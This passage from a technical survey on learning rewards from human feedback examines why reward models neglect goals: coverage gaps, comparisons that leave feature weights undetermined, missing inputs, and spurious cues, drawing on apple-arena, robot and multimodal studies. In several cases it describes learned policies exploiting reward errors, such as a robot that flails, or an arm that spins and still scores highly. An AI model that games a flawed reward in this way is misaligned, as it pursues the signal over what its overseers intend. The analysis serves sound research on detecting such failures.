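Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a reward they designed to get a misleadingly low distance from the true reward. In a maze where a ball has to go round a wall to reach a goal, this "Mirage" reward matches the true one everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from random movement, its distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than that of any learned reward they tested. On transitions from an expert, the distance was practically zero. The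 difference showed up only on a mixture of random and expert movement, which often got round the wall and then strayed from the goal. There the distance was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned rewards.

Sampling more widely also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's standardisation step evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related difficulty of comparing rewards when the sample contains few of the possible transitions.

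EPIC also needs a second reward function, and the true one is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing models trained by different methods or on different data, since a result that several of them share is more likely to be correct. This helps detect neglected objects only if the models were trained on different data. Two models trained on the same 700 sketches would probably share any gap the sketches left, so the EPIC distance between them would be small.

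## How human feedback leaves an object without a signal

A reward model learns to respond to an object from human judgements that depend on the object. If the feedback contains few such judgements, the model can fit the feedback well and still hardly respond to the object. Coverage is the degree to which the situations in the feedback represent those that the agent will meet or consider. A coverage gap is a set of situations that matter to the task but are too rare in the feedback for the reward model to have learned to respond to them.

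### Rare events

In the apple experiment, only about 10 of the first 500 clips that Rahtz and colleagues used for feedback showed the agent eating an apple. In the version with simple labels, "good" applied only to the moment of eating, so the reward model could learn almost nothing about the goal from the other clips in that first round. This largely explains why the resulting agent ate barely one apple per episode.

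The imbalance is even greater if we count frames instead of clips. The first round yielded about 20,000 scored frames. If the label "good" applies to about five frames per apple, it covers about 50 frames, or 0.25% of the total.

Suppose, more generously, that 2% of the training examples have a target of 1 and the rest have a target of 0. A model that always outputs 0 is wrong only on the 2%, so its mean squared error is 0.02. A model that has learned what an apple is worth, but has a typical error of 0.15 on every example, does worse, with a mean squared error of 0.15² = 0.0225. A network can do better than both, but learning about apples can reduce its error by at most 0.02. In random batches of 64 examples, about a quarter contain no apple.

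A second round of feedback may not help. The search for clips with extreme predicted rewards follows the gradient of the predicted reward back to the agent's actions. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that this works poorly with simple labels, because the predicted reward changes only after large and very specific changes to the actions. They could not test this because their reward models for simple labels were too poor. If they are right, whatever is rare in the first round tends to stay rare in the second.

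For the sketches, they corrected the imbalance by sorting the frames into three groups according to the height of the curve:

| Situation | Sketch height | Share of each batch |
|---|---|---|
| Close to an apple | 0.7 to 1 | 0.4 |
| Close to a hazard | -1 to -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Close to neither | -0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 |

A batch of 64 then contains about 26 frames with an apple at close range. If the target for these frames is 1, always predicting 0 adds 0.4 to the loss from the apples alone, 20 times as much as in the example above.

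Balancing the batches repeats examples without adding new ones. Training ran for 20,000 batches, so the network saw about 512,000 frames from the "close to an apple" group. If the pool contained 500 such frames, each appeared about 1,000 times, always with the same wall behind the apple. Balancing also raises the predicted reward for anything that resembles an apple. Suppose a blurred green patch is equally common in frames with and without an apple, and the target is 1 for frames with an apple and 0 for the rest. The best prediction for the patch is then 0.02 if 2% of the training frames show an apple, and 0.4 if 40% do.

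The three groups are also broad. A distant apple has a sketch height of 0.25, which puts it in the same group as a bare wall. Ignoring it adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the loss per frame, a sixteenth of what ignoring an apple right in front of the agent adds. Close views of the gated apple share a group with close views of the other two, so a batch can have its full share of apples but hardly any frames of the gated one. Balancing should therefore help most when the model doesn't respond to close apples at all, and less when it fails only on distant apples or on one of the three apples.

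### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons have a further limitation, because the reward model can learn only from differences between the two clips. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is a measurable aspect of the situation, such as closeness to an apple. Write φₖ(A) for the total of feature k over clip A, and θₖ for its weight. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

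$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_k \theta_k\,[\phi_k(A) - \phi_k(B)]\right)}$$

If feature k has the same total in both clips of every pair, its term is always 0 and the probabilities do not depend on θₖ, so the answers contain no information about this weight. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general principle that no amount of preference data can distinguish two rewards that lead to the same preferences.

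If both clips in every pair show an apple at the same distance, the reward model can't learn the apple's value, even from thousands of comparisons. A few pairs in which only one clip shows an apple would be more useful.

Most training procedures use regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which reduces the weight for the apple to 0 if the data do not favour any particular value. Without this penalty, gradient descent leaves the weight at its initial value, which is usually close to 0. In both cases, the predicted reward hardly depends on the apple.

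A feature that never differs between the clips people compare causes problems only if the agent can choose between plans that differ in it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a harmless example, in which two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparisons between them determine only the second feature's weight, but the choice between them depends only on that weight too.

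More often, the feature differs in a few pairs, so its weight can be estimated, but only imprecisely. Suppose there are 500 comparisons, and the features differ independently of each other and by equal amounts whenever they differ. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true weight, is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons in which the feature differs. A feature that differs in only 5 of the 500 has a standard error √(500/5) = 10 times that of a feature that differs in all of them.

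The size of the standard error follows from the second derivative of the loss, which Zhu and colleagues calculate. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference to this derivative, where p is the probability that the person prefers clip A. If the clips differ only by 1 in an apple feature whose true weight is 1, p is 0.73 and each comparison adds about 0.2. The standard error is one over the square root of the total, so it is about 0.1 after 500 comparisons and about 1, as large as the weight itself, after 5.

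With five answers, the estimated weight depends heavily on chance. There is about a one in eight chance that the person prefers the clip without the apple at least three times, which would make the estimated weight negative. There is about a one in five chance that the person prefers the clip with the apple all five times. The best-fitting weight is then infinite, so some regularisation is unavoidable.

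Regularisation shrinks the weights of rare features most. Suppose the clip with the apple wins 80% of comparisons, and a penalty of half the squared weight is added to the total loss. Without the penalty, the apple's estimated weight is 1.39. With it, the estimate is 1.37 if the clip wins 400 of 500 comparisons, but only 0.68 if it wins 4 of 5.

Reward sketches avoid part of this difficulty because they give every frame its own value. An apple has to be in view in some frames but not others, but it does not have to differ between two clips that someone compared. The argument about comparisons therefore applies more to robots trained on preferences than to the apple incident.

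Comparisons can also fail to determine the best policy for reasons unrelated to rarity. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this for several cases, including tasks that can end early. Two rewards that differ by a constant predict the same preferences but may have different optimal policies. In the apple arena, eating the gated apple ends the episode. If a reward learned from comparisons were too high by 0.1 at every step, an agent would collect 60 extra points, before discounting, by waiting another 600 steps to eat the apple. It might avoid the apple even though the reward model responded to it correctly.

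### The coverage condition

Zhu and colleagues state precisely what the comparisons have to cover. Let xᵢ be the vector of feature differences in the i-th of n comparisons. The matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

describes how much the compared options differ in each direction of the feature space. Write e for the difference between the estimated and the true weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

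$$e^{\top}(\Sigma + \lambda I)\,e \;\le\; C\left(\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2\right)$$

Here d is the number of features, B is the maximum length of the weight vector, γ depends on how large the rewards can be, and C is a constant. The number λ can be 0 if the comparisons vary in every direction in which the weights can differ. Otherwise it must be positive.

The right-hand side shrinks as people make more comparisons, provided λ shrinks too. But on the left-hand side, an error in a feature's weight counts less when the compared options differ less in that feature. Suppose the feature differs by 1 in a fraction f of the comparisons, and its differences are uncorrelated with those of the other features. With λ = 0, an error of size e in its weight adds fe² to the left-hand side. For f = 0.01, the bound allows an error 10 times as large as for f = 1, in line with the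 standard errors above. As f approaches 0, the error allowed in this weight grows without limit.

A guarantee about behaviour needs a further factor. Zhu and colleagues prove that the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most the square root of the bound above, up to a constant, multiplied by

$$\left\lVert (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s, \pi^*(s)) - v\right] \right\rVert$$

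where π* is the best policy and v is a reference point, for which they suggest the most common feature vector in the data. This factor is small if the comparisons vary in the directions in which the best behaviour differs from the reference. In the apple arena, good behaviour differs from ordinary wandering mainly in closeness to apples, so closeness to apples has to vary between the options that people compare.

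The guarantee is for a cautious method that judges each policy by its lowest value under any weights that are plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy based on the ordinary estimate instead falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one. They connect this failure to agents exploiting errors in a learned reward.

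Caution is a sensible defence against false positives, but it does little for a neglected apple. If the data don't determine the apple's value, a cautious method will tend to assign it a low one, which gives the agent even less reason to approach. The coverage factor is also large in this case, so the theorem's guarantee is weak.

These results assume the reward is linear in features known in advance. A network that works from pixels has to learn what an apple looks like as well as what it is worth. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, with a term that does not vanish however many comparisons there are. They leave open how to remove this term.

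More recent theory uses a similar condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies several agents that learn from preferences after an attacker has changed a fraction of the data. Its strongest assumption, uniform coverage, is that the compared trajectories differ by at least a fixed amount in every direction of the feature space. It adds a separate condition on how well the recordings cover what the agents can do in the world. The apple experiment illustrates why these conditions are separate. The dynamics model could learn what apples look like from 10 million frames, while the reward model had to learn their value from about 25,000 scored frames.

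In the analysis by Nika and colleagues, the possible error in the reward is inversely proportional to the coverage. In the example with 500 comparisons, coverage of the apple is so low that an attacker who can change 1% of the answers can change all five that concern it.

### Labels that undervalue the object

Ordinary faults in the labels can leave an object without a signal, even without an attacker, if they mostly affect that object. In the apple experiment, the contractor had rules for doubtful cases. The right height was 0 if the video was too blurry to make out, and -1 close to a hazard, even with an apple nearby. An apple that was partly missing, see-through, distorted or too dark counted as absent. These rules are reasonable, but each lowers the score of some frames that contain an apple, and none raises it.

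Suppose 40% of the frames right next to an apple are so unclear that they get 0 instead of 1. If the network cannot tell these frames from the clear ones, its best prediction for both is the average, 0.6. The agent would still approach the apple, but the predicted reward would not reach the 0.7 needed for the bonus. The network's response to apples would disappear only if nearly all of the relevant frames were unclear. This is most plausible for distant apples, which occupy few pixels.

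The link between the sketching rules and the missing response is an inference. Rahtz and colleagues do not trace the incident to these rules.

Random inconsistency is a less likely explanation. The contractors struggled to judge distances consistently, so they could give the same distance different heights in different clips. Errors in both directions largely cancel out when the network averages over many frames, so they should make the response less precise but not remove it.

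Rahtz and colleagues also looked for bad sketches by training a small reward model, inspecting the sketches it fitted worst and correcting those with errors. They repeated this until they found no more problems. The method efficiently finds sketches that disagree with the others. But if every sketch of a distant apple is too low, the small model fits them all well and none stands out.

People sometimes overlook a feature. They can also notice the object and want the agent to reach it, but score a good route badly because they are wrong about what will happen on the way. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested the effect of such beliefs in a randomised trial with 211 participants, most of them students (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, 2026).

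The participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie on a grid without falling into holes. The pictures showed either grass or ice. Some participants then read that the ground was stable, and others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone. None of the participants saw the elf carry out a plan, so they could not find out whether the text was true.

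After reading the text, participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, correcting a route by dragging its points, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to replan. Shaheen and colleagues measured how closely the results resembled the best routes for slippery ground as opposed to stable ground.

On grass, the two texts moved the perceived risk 1.33 standard deviations apart, and on ice 0.92. Where the perceived risk was one standard deviation higher, the feedback was 0.45 standard deviations closer to the routes for slippery ground on grass, and 0.36 closer on ice. Multiplying the two steps gives the effect of the text that went through perceived risk:

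| Picture | Effect through perceived risk | 95% interval | Remaining effect of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.55 | 0.66 |

Shaheen and colleagues found no evidence that these effects differed between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not solve the problem.

The trial gives good evidence that the text changed the feedback, because participants were randomly assigned a version to read. The role of perceived risk is less certain, because the experimenters measured this belief rather than assigning it. Some of the remaining effect may come from participants who did what they thought the text called for. The texts were also much blunter than most real misunderstandings. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward model on the feedback, so the trial does not show how wrong a learned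 reward would be.

In the apple arena, someone who believed that the button did nothing would see no reason to prefer a plan that involves stepping on it. Such beliefs could have little effect on the sketches, because the sketching rules depended on what was visible and how close it was. Mistaken beliefs are more likely to matter when people compare or correct whole plans.

### Why held-out loss can miss the gap

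The usual check on a reward model is its held-out loss, the average error on feedback kept out of training. Rahtz and colleagues split each of the three groups of frames separately into training and test data, so that the few frames close to an apple could not all end up in the training data. They still found that the held-out loss was a relatively poor guide to how well the agent performed.

They suggest two main reasons. The sketched clips did not necessarily represent what the agent would encounter after deployment. The sketches were also inconsistent, while the bonus depended on exact values. An error that barely raised the loss could therefore still make the agent lose the bonus.

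A reward model's failure to respond to an object can go unnoticed for similar reasons. The test frames come from the same pool as the training frames, so if the pool contains few close views of the gated apple, the test data do too. If the contractor gave unclear apples a 0, then 0 counts as correct in the test data. Because of the separate groups, a complete failure to respond to close apples should have raised the held-out loss, but a failure limited to distant apples or to one unusual view might hardly have changed it.

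A low loss can guarantee good behaviour, but how low it has to be depends on the rarest situation that matters. Suppose that we sort all the frames the agent might consider into kinds whose members have the same true and predicted rewards. Let ε be the average absolute error on the test data, and let p be the share of the rarest kind. Even if all of the error falls on this kind, the error there is at most

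$$\frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

If the average error on the test data is small enough, every reward is nearly right and the planner's choice is nearly the best. But if the rarest kind of case makes up 0.1% of the test data, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 on it requires an average error below 0.0001. If that kind does not occur in the test data, even an average error of 0 does not guarantee that its reward is close to right.

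Whatever average error is considered acceptable, a reward model can score every frame of the gated apple 0 and still pass if those frames are rare enough in the test data. With a limit of 0.02, for example, it can pass if they make up less than 2% of the data and it scores everything else correctly.

Tien and colleagues also found large mismatches of this kind in simulated robot tasks other than spoon-feeding. Their reward model for a reaching task was right on 96.6% of held-out comparisons, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. For a robot that scratches an itch, the reward model was right on 92.8% of comparisons, and the corresponding success rates were 1% and 97%.

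The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the held-out comparisons, the reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it gave a high score to a folded arm that was also spinning. In some experiments, higher validation accuracy even went with worse behaviour. In these cases the reward model scored bad behaviour too highly, so they do not show how often a good held-out result hides a failure to respond to an object.

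Research on language models helps explain when held-out scores are useful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead, because reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's outputs. In experiments that support this, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on a general benchmark correlated negatively with the quality of the trained language model, and predicted it much less well than accuracy on prompts from the training set did.

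*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced that benchmark, reports that a reward model's score strongly predicts how well it works when it is used only to pick the best of several finished answers. With reinforcement learning, the outcome also depends on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. The planner in the apple experiment also picked the best of many candidates, so held-out loss might have predicted its performance better if the test clips had been more like the planner's rollouts.

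Choosing between designs by their held-out error also has risks. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes tests of five designs for policies that imitate demonstrations on a low-cost robot arm. For every design, more demonstrations led to lower held-out error and more successes. But when each design was trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to do worse, and the one with the lowest error in the study succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. These policies do not use a reward model, so the result is only an analogy.

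Rahtz and colleagues briefly tried a test set meant to check directly how a reward model responds to apples. They started far from an apple in the learned simulator, walked straight towards it and carefully drew the sketches themselves. A reward model that gives no signal for the apple would clearly fail on such clips. But each of the six versions of the arena needed its own set, and they judged this not worth the time. They instead chose the reward model's training settings by how well the agent performed in the actual arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in the real world. They write that, with more time, a careful test set would probably have been the most principled solution.

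## When the reward model cannot see the object or credits something else

More sketches of apples help a reward model that has had too few of them, but not one whose input leaves out what the score depends on, or one that already predicts people's judgements well from something other than the apple. In those two cases, a developer who collects more feedback of the same kind will mostly get a model that makes the same mistake more precisely.

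### What a single frame leaves out

In the arena used by Rahtz and colleagues, the only visible sign that the agent has eaten an apple is that the apple disappears. A reward model has to compare at least two frames to recognise this, but the one that learned from sketches received one frame at a time. A frame from just after the agent eats an apple may show a bare wall, just as it would if there had never been an apple.

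A model must give the same score to two situations that look identical to it. Training on squared error pushes that score towards the average of what the situations deserve:

$$\hat r(o) = \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid o\,]$$

where o is the frame and r is the score a person would give. Suppose the frame just after eating deserves 1, all other frames of a bare wall deserve 0, and 1% of bare-wall frames follow eating. The best prediction for all of them is 0.01, and the mean squared error cannot fall below 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Ten times as many labels would only pin down the 0.01 more exactly.

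Rahtz and colleagues worked around this limit. Their sketches depend on the distance to the nearest visible apple, which a single frame can show, and the hand-written bonus supplies the memory by detecting a sudden drop in the predicted reward. Because the bonus jumps from 0 to 100 at a threshold, a planner cannot improve a plan by following the bonus's gradient, so they had to use one that samples whole sequences of actions.

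The version with simple labels received five frames at a time. If the frames are consecutive, they span less than a tenth of a second, which is long enough to show an apple vanishing but too short to include one that the agent ate two seconds earlier. The training data still had too few clips of eating, so a longer input can fix one fault without filling gaps in the data.

The dynamics model had a longer memory because it summarised the observations so far in an internal state, but it turned each predicted state into a picture before the reward model scored it. A reward model with access to the internal state might have detected that an apple had just disappeared.

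Looking back, Rahtz and colleagues recommend considering carefully at the start of a project whether a reward model without memory will be enough. They also found sketches awkward for tasks with several stages. Annotators can draw a separate curve for each stage, but then some other mechanism has to handle the jumps between them. Drawing one curve for the whole task requires the annotator to remember everything that has happened in the episode.

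The single-frame limit does not explain the apple incident, because one frame is enough to show an apple in plain view.

Tien and colleagues measured how much a missing input can hurt performance. In their spoon-feeding task, they hid the information about the food from the reward model but still gave it the distance between spoon and mouth.

| Reward used to train the policy | Food information available | Success |
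|---|---|---|
| Learned from comparisons | Yes | 97% |
| Learned from comparisons | No | 4% |
| True reward | No | 99% |

With the learned reward and no food information, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The last row shows that a policy can feed someone well without observing the food, as long as the reward it learns from takes the food into account. (The 97% is well above the 60% that the same task reached in the experiment described earlier, so the set-up clearly matters, but the fall to 4% is much larger than that difference.)

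The EPIC distance to the true reward, where 0 means equivalent, helps distinguish a missing input from a coverage gap. Without the food information, the learned reward's distance was 0.68 on the kind of behaviour used for the comparisons and 0.70 on the behaviour seen during reinforcement learning. With it, the distances were 0.17 and 0.31. A missing input therefore causes large errors even where the feedback has good coverage, whereas a coverage gap causes them mainly elsewhere. Without a true reward for comparison, a developer can look for pairs of situations that a person scores differently but that give the model the same input. Many such pairs mean that the model needs another input.

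### Features the robot does not have

Some robots use a reward that is a weighted sum of a few features. This lets them learn from a handful of corrections, but the predicted reward cannot respond to anything that affects none of the features. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table and its reward has features for the height of the arm and the tilt of the cup. If somebody puts a laptop in the way, no choice of weights will make the robot avoid it.

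If the person pushes the arm away from the laptop and the push also lowers the arm a little, the robot may wrongly conclude that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

A method by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, lets the robot notice that its list is incomplete. They call it Feature Expansive Reward Learning, or FERL. After each push, the robot works out the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. Its confidence in its own list is then

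$$\hat\beta \propto \frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert a^*\rVert^2}$$

where a is the actual push and a* is the efficient one. Suppose the person pushes with a strength of 5. If the efficient push has a strength of 4.9, the denominator is about 1, and the known features explain the correction well. If a strength of 1 would have been enough, the denominator is 24 and the confidence is about 24 times lower. The person has spent a lot of effort on something that the robot's features hardly register.

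If the confidence is above a threshold, the robot adjusts its weights as usual. Otherwise, it asks the person to teach it a new feature with "feature traces". For the laptop, the person places the arm directly above it, then guides the arm away until the distance is comfortable, and repeats this in several directions and from several heights. The feature's value should decrease steadily along each trace.

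A small neural network learns the feature from pairs of states within a trace, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley-Terry model but with feature values in place of predicted returns. An average trace in the experiments had 31 states, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give about 4,650. The training also encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0 and uses the original push to adjust that weight.

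Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a real arm with seven joints. Four expert traces were enough to learn a good feature for the laptop or for table height, but more complex features needed more traces. In three further tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third that mattered as much as the more important of the two. They compared FERL with a neural network that learned the reward from expert demonstrations. The network received the known features as well as the raw positions, and it had more data in total than FERL because an average demonstration had 61 states.

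FERL's reward was closer to the true reward for every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001). It also improved as the number of traces rose to ten, while the other network showed no such trend with more demonstrations.

Twelve people who were new to the method then taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. When the robot lacked only one feature, their traces, combined with expert corrections, led to better rewards than expert demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001). The novices' traces gave no reliable advantage when the robot had to build its whole reward from features they taught. Bobu and colleagues partly blame the simulator, which the pandemic forced them to use, and several participants complained about the mouse.

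The participants were told which feature to teach, and most had a technical background. Someone at home may only know that the robot makes them uncomfortable, which is hard to turn into a trace. The comparisons measure the quality of the reward after teaching, so they do not show how often the threshold misses an incomplete feature list or raises a false alarm. A clumsy push could lower the confidence even when the list is complete. If avoiding the laptop always lowers the arm, the known features may explain the push well, and the robot will not ask about the missing one.

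Checking whether any setting of the weights explains the feedback can distinguish a missing feature from a coverage gap. With a coverage gap, the reward has a weight for the laptop and the model fits the existing feedback, but that feedback varies too little to determine the weight. With a missing feature, people react to the laptop in ways that no setting of the weights explains. Once the robot has the feature, a correction it has already received can be enough to set the weight. This check doesn't transfer directly to the apple experiment, where the network worked from pixels and had no fixed list of features.

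### A scratching robot that learned to flail

A reward model can also have every input it needs and still rely on the wrong ones. In one of Tien and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot has to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The true reward counts a scratch only if the tool touches the right place, has moved a minimum distance since the previous contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received the tool's position and force at the current and previous steps, which was in principle enough to determine whether the robot was scratching.

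The success rates given earlier came from reward models trained on about 52,000 comparisons. Tien and colleagues also trained reward models on smaller sets. Each cell in the table below gives the share of held-out comparisons that the reward model got right, followed by the success rate of the resulting policy.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
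|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 94% / 4% | 96% / 5% | 97% / 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89% / 6% | 96% / 44% | 98% / 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 87% / 0% | 92% / 0.3% | 93% / 1% | 97% |

More comparisons helped a great deal in the feeding task, but in the scratching task they made the reward model more accurate and left the policy practically useless. The robot kept the tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in a circle. The reward model had learned to reward movement at two of the arm's joints, which happened to correlate with good runs in the training data.

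However, the increase in data is smaller than it looks, because the comparisons are all the possible pairs from 40, 120 and 324 recorded runs. The largest set has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only about eight times as many runs. The model might have learned more from a set with far more runs.

Tien and colleagues also tried a larger network, error-free preferences and the removal of inputs that do not affect the true reward, but none of these produced a policy that could scratch. Adding an input that indicates whether the robot has just scratched successfully raised performance sharply. It also kept the policy's behaviour closer to the runs in the training data (an estimated divergence of 8.6, compared with 15.6 without the input).

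They suspect that the reward model tends to learn simple cues that hold throughout a run rather than a rule that combines many variables, each of which matters only at certain moments. This fits its training. The model was trained to predict which of two whole runs was better, and there are probably simpler differences between a robot that scratches well and one that flails, such as how close the tool stays to the itch. Getting 93% of the comparisons right may therefore not require the model to detect scratches at all.

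Results from a running task support this explanation. The task's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly. With 780 comparisons, the reward model still scored the policy trained on its own predictions above a better policy trained on the true reward. With 7,140 comparisons it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the better policy clearly higher.

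Irrelevant inputs can make the problem worse. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, and removing all of them improved it greatly. In the feeding task, removing them did not help, because the misleading cue was the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which is relevant to the task.

A wrong cue is harder to distinguish from a coverage gap than a missing input is, because both a wrong cue and a coverage gap can produce a reward model that looks good on the feedback and fails elsewhere. When Tien and colleagues compared two sizes of network, the larger one was slightly closer to the true reward on the feedback distribution (an EPIC distance of 0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the behaviour seen during reinforcement learning (0.71 against 0.60). Either fault could produce this pattern.

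For scratching, three reasons suggest that rarity is not the whole explanation. The recorded runs came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random movement, including none, and the expert scratches successfully 97% of the time. The extra input can be calculated from the inputs the model already had, so it adds no new information. In a preliminary test of iterative training, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest policy's own behaviour, ten runs at a time for 50 rounds, and the policy still performed poorly. But the first two reasons don't rule out a shortage of unusual failures, such as flailing right next to the itch. The feeding robot's failure is closer to an ordinary coverage gap, because few recorded runs went behind the person's head.

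### Reward models that ignore the picture

Reward models for language models can also learn to rely on cues unrelated to what people prefer. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tries to prevent this by training the model to predict preferences while limiting how much information it can retain about an answer.

The paper treats this as a problem of generalisation, since a model that has learned irrelevant patterns from its training comparisons will judge new answers less well. But a limit of this kind does not guarantee that the model uses everything it should, because a cue that is easy to learn and usually right may use up what the limit allows.

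Multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about an image, are a clear example of models neglecting an input. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three sets of preference comparisons and then removed the images. The table shows the share of comparisons the models got right when the training and test data came from the same set.

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
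|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A reward model that has never received an image does almost as well as one that always has. In POVID, the likely reason is that the bad answers are good answers with false details inserted, and these details often have little to do with the question. A reward model can learn to mark down such additions without checking them against the image.

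The shortcut stops working on other data. Across the six pairings of different training and test sets, the models trained with images averaged 68.1% accuracy, compared with 91.4% on their own sets. In one pairing, a model trained on POVID got only 47.8% right, which is worse than guessing.

To test whether the shortcut was responsible, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model got the comparison right. The models with images scored 39.5 percentage points lower on average where the text-only model failed. Even a model that used the images properly would probably show some of this difference, because the comparisons that the text-only model gets wrong are likely to be more often difficult or mislabelled. But a difference of this size is hard to explain if the models relied mainly on the images.

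Every comparison in these sets has an image, but the image often isn't needed to tell which answer is better. A text-only model gets 99.5% of the POVID comparisons right, so only about one in 200 gives the reward model a clear reason to use the image. In VLFeedback, about one in seven does. The fault in POVID is therefore close to a coverage gap, but the shortage is of comparisons that depend on the image rather than of any kind of picture.

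In VLFeedback, adding data of the same kind was not the decisive factor, according to Li and colleagues. They obtained a larger improvement by changing the weight of each comparison during training. A text-only model trains alongside the main one, and the weight is

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L}$$

where L_text and L are the two models' losses on that comparison. Suppose the text-only model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.2 and the main model gives it 0.7. The losses are 1.61 and 0.36, and the weight is 0.82. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8, the weight is only 0.19. Comparisons that the text cannot settle therefore count for more.

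This raised the average on unfamiliar sets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it by about one point on familiar ones. The comparisons were the same, so the data already contained at least some of the information needed to use the images.

Reweighting also matters when a reward model is used to choose between answers. Li and colleagues had a model generate 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. Without selection, the model scored 43.4 on a general test of visual understanding. The score fell to 39.9 with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V, but rose to 44.5 with the reweighted version.

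### The swap test

Removing the image shows whether a reward model can get the comparisons right from the rest of the input. It doesn't show directly whether the model uses the image when it has one, and the missing image may itself cause errors in a model that has always received one. A swap test avoids both problems by replacing the image with another ordinary image that changes the right answer.

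The same test works for a reward model that may be ignoring the question. "Canberra" is the better answer if the question asks for the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" is better if it asks for the largest city. A reward model that judges only the answers will prefer the same one for both questions.

It is not enough to check whether the score of one answer moves. Suppose the scores are as follows:

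| Question | Canberra | Sydney | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| What is the largest city in Australia? | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Both scores rise by 3 when the question changes, but the model still prefers Canberra by the same margin. The rise has no effect on the choice between answers. It is also largely arbitrary, because the two answers in a training comparison normally belong to the same question, and anything that the question adds to both scores cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The useful quantity is the change in the difference:

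$$S = \left[\hat r(q, a_1) - \hat r(q, a_2)\right] - \left[\hat r(q', a_1) - \hat r(q', a_2)\right]$$

where q and q′ are the two questions and a₁ and a₂ are the two answers. In the table, S is 0. A model that understood both questions would have a positive difference for the first and a negative one for the second, so S would be clearly positive. For an image, the two pictures take the place of q and q′.

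Ordinary preference data rarely contain such swaps. People usually compare two answers to one question, and seldom judge whether the same answer suits one question better than another. If the better answer is nearly always more fluent or more detailed, a model can do well on held-out comparisons without using the question. Li and colleagues always kept the question in their experiments, so their results are evidence only about the neglect of images.

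A failed swap alone does not identify the cause. If the model passes for subjects that are common in the training data and fails for rare ones, a coverage gap is the more likely cause. If it fails for common subjects too, the developer can train a second model without the question or image and compare the two. If the second model does nearly as well, the feedback hardly requires that input, and more feedback of the same kind will not change this. If the second model does much worse, the feedback does require the input, and the developer should check whether the input reaches the network intact and whether the network can use it.

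## How a missing signal turns into a neglected goal

A reward that stays flat around an apple doesn't penalize the agent for approaching it. Whether the agent neglects the apple depends on what else the reward model responds to, and on whether the agent uses the scores to choose between plans or to train a policy.

### When a planner compares nearly equal plans

Take a planner with the settings that Rahtz and colleagues used, which adds up predicted rewards over 100 steps with a discount of 0.99. A constant reward of c per step then gives a return of

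$$c\,\frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 63.4\,c$$

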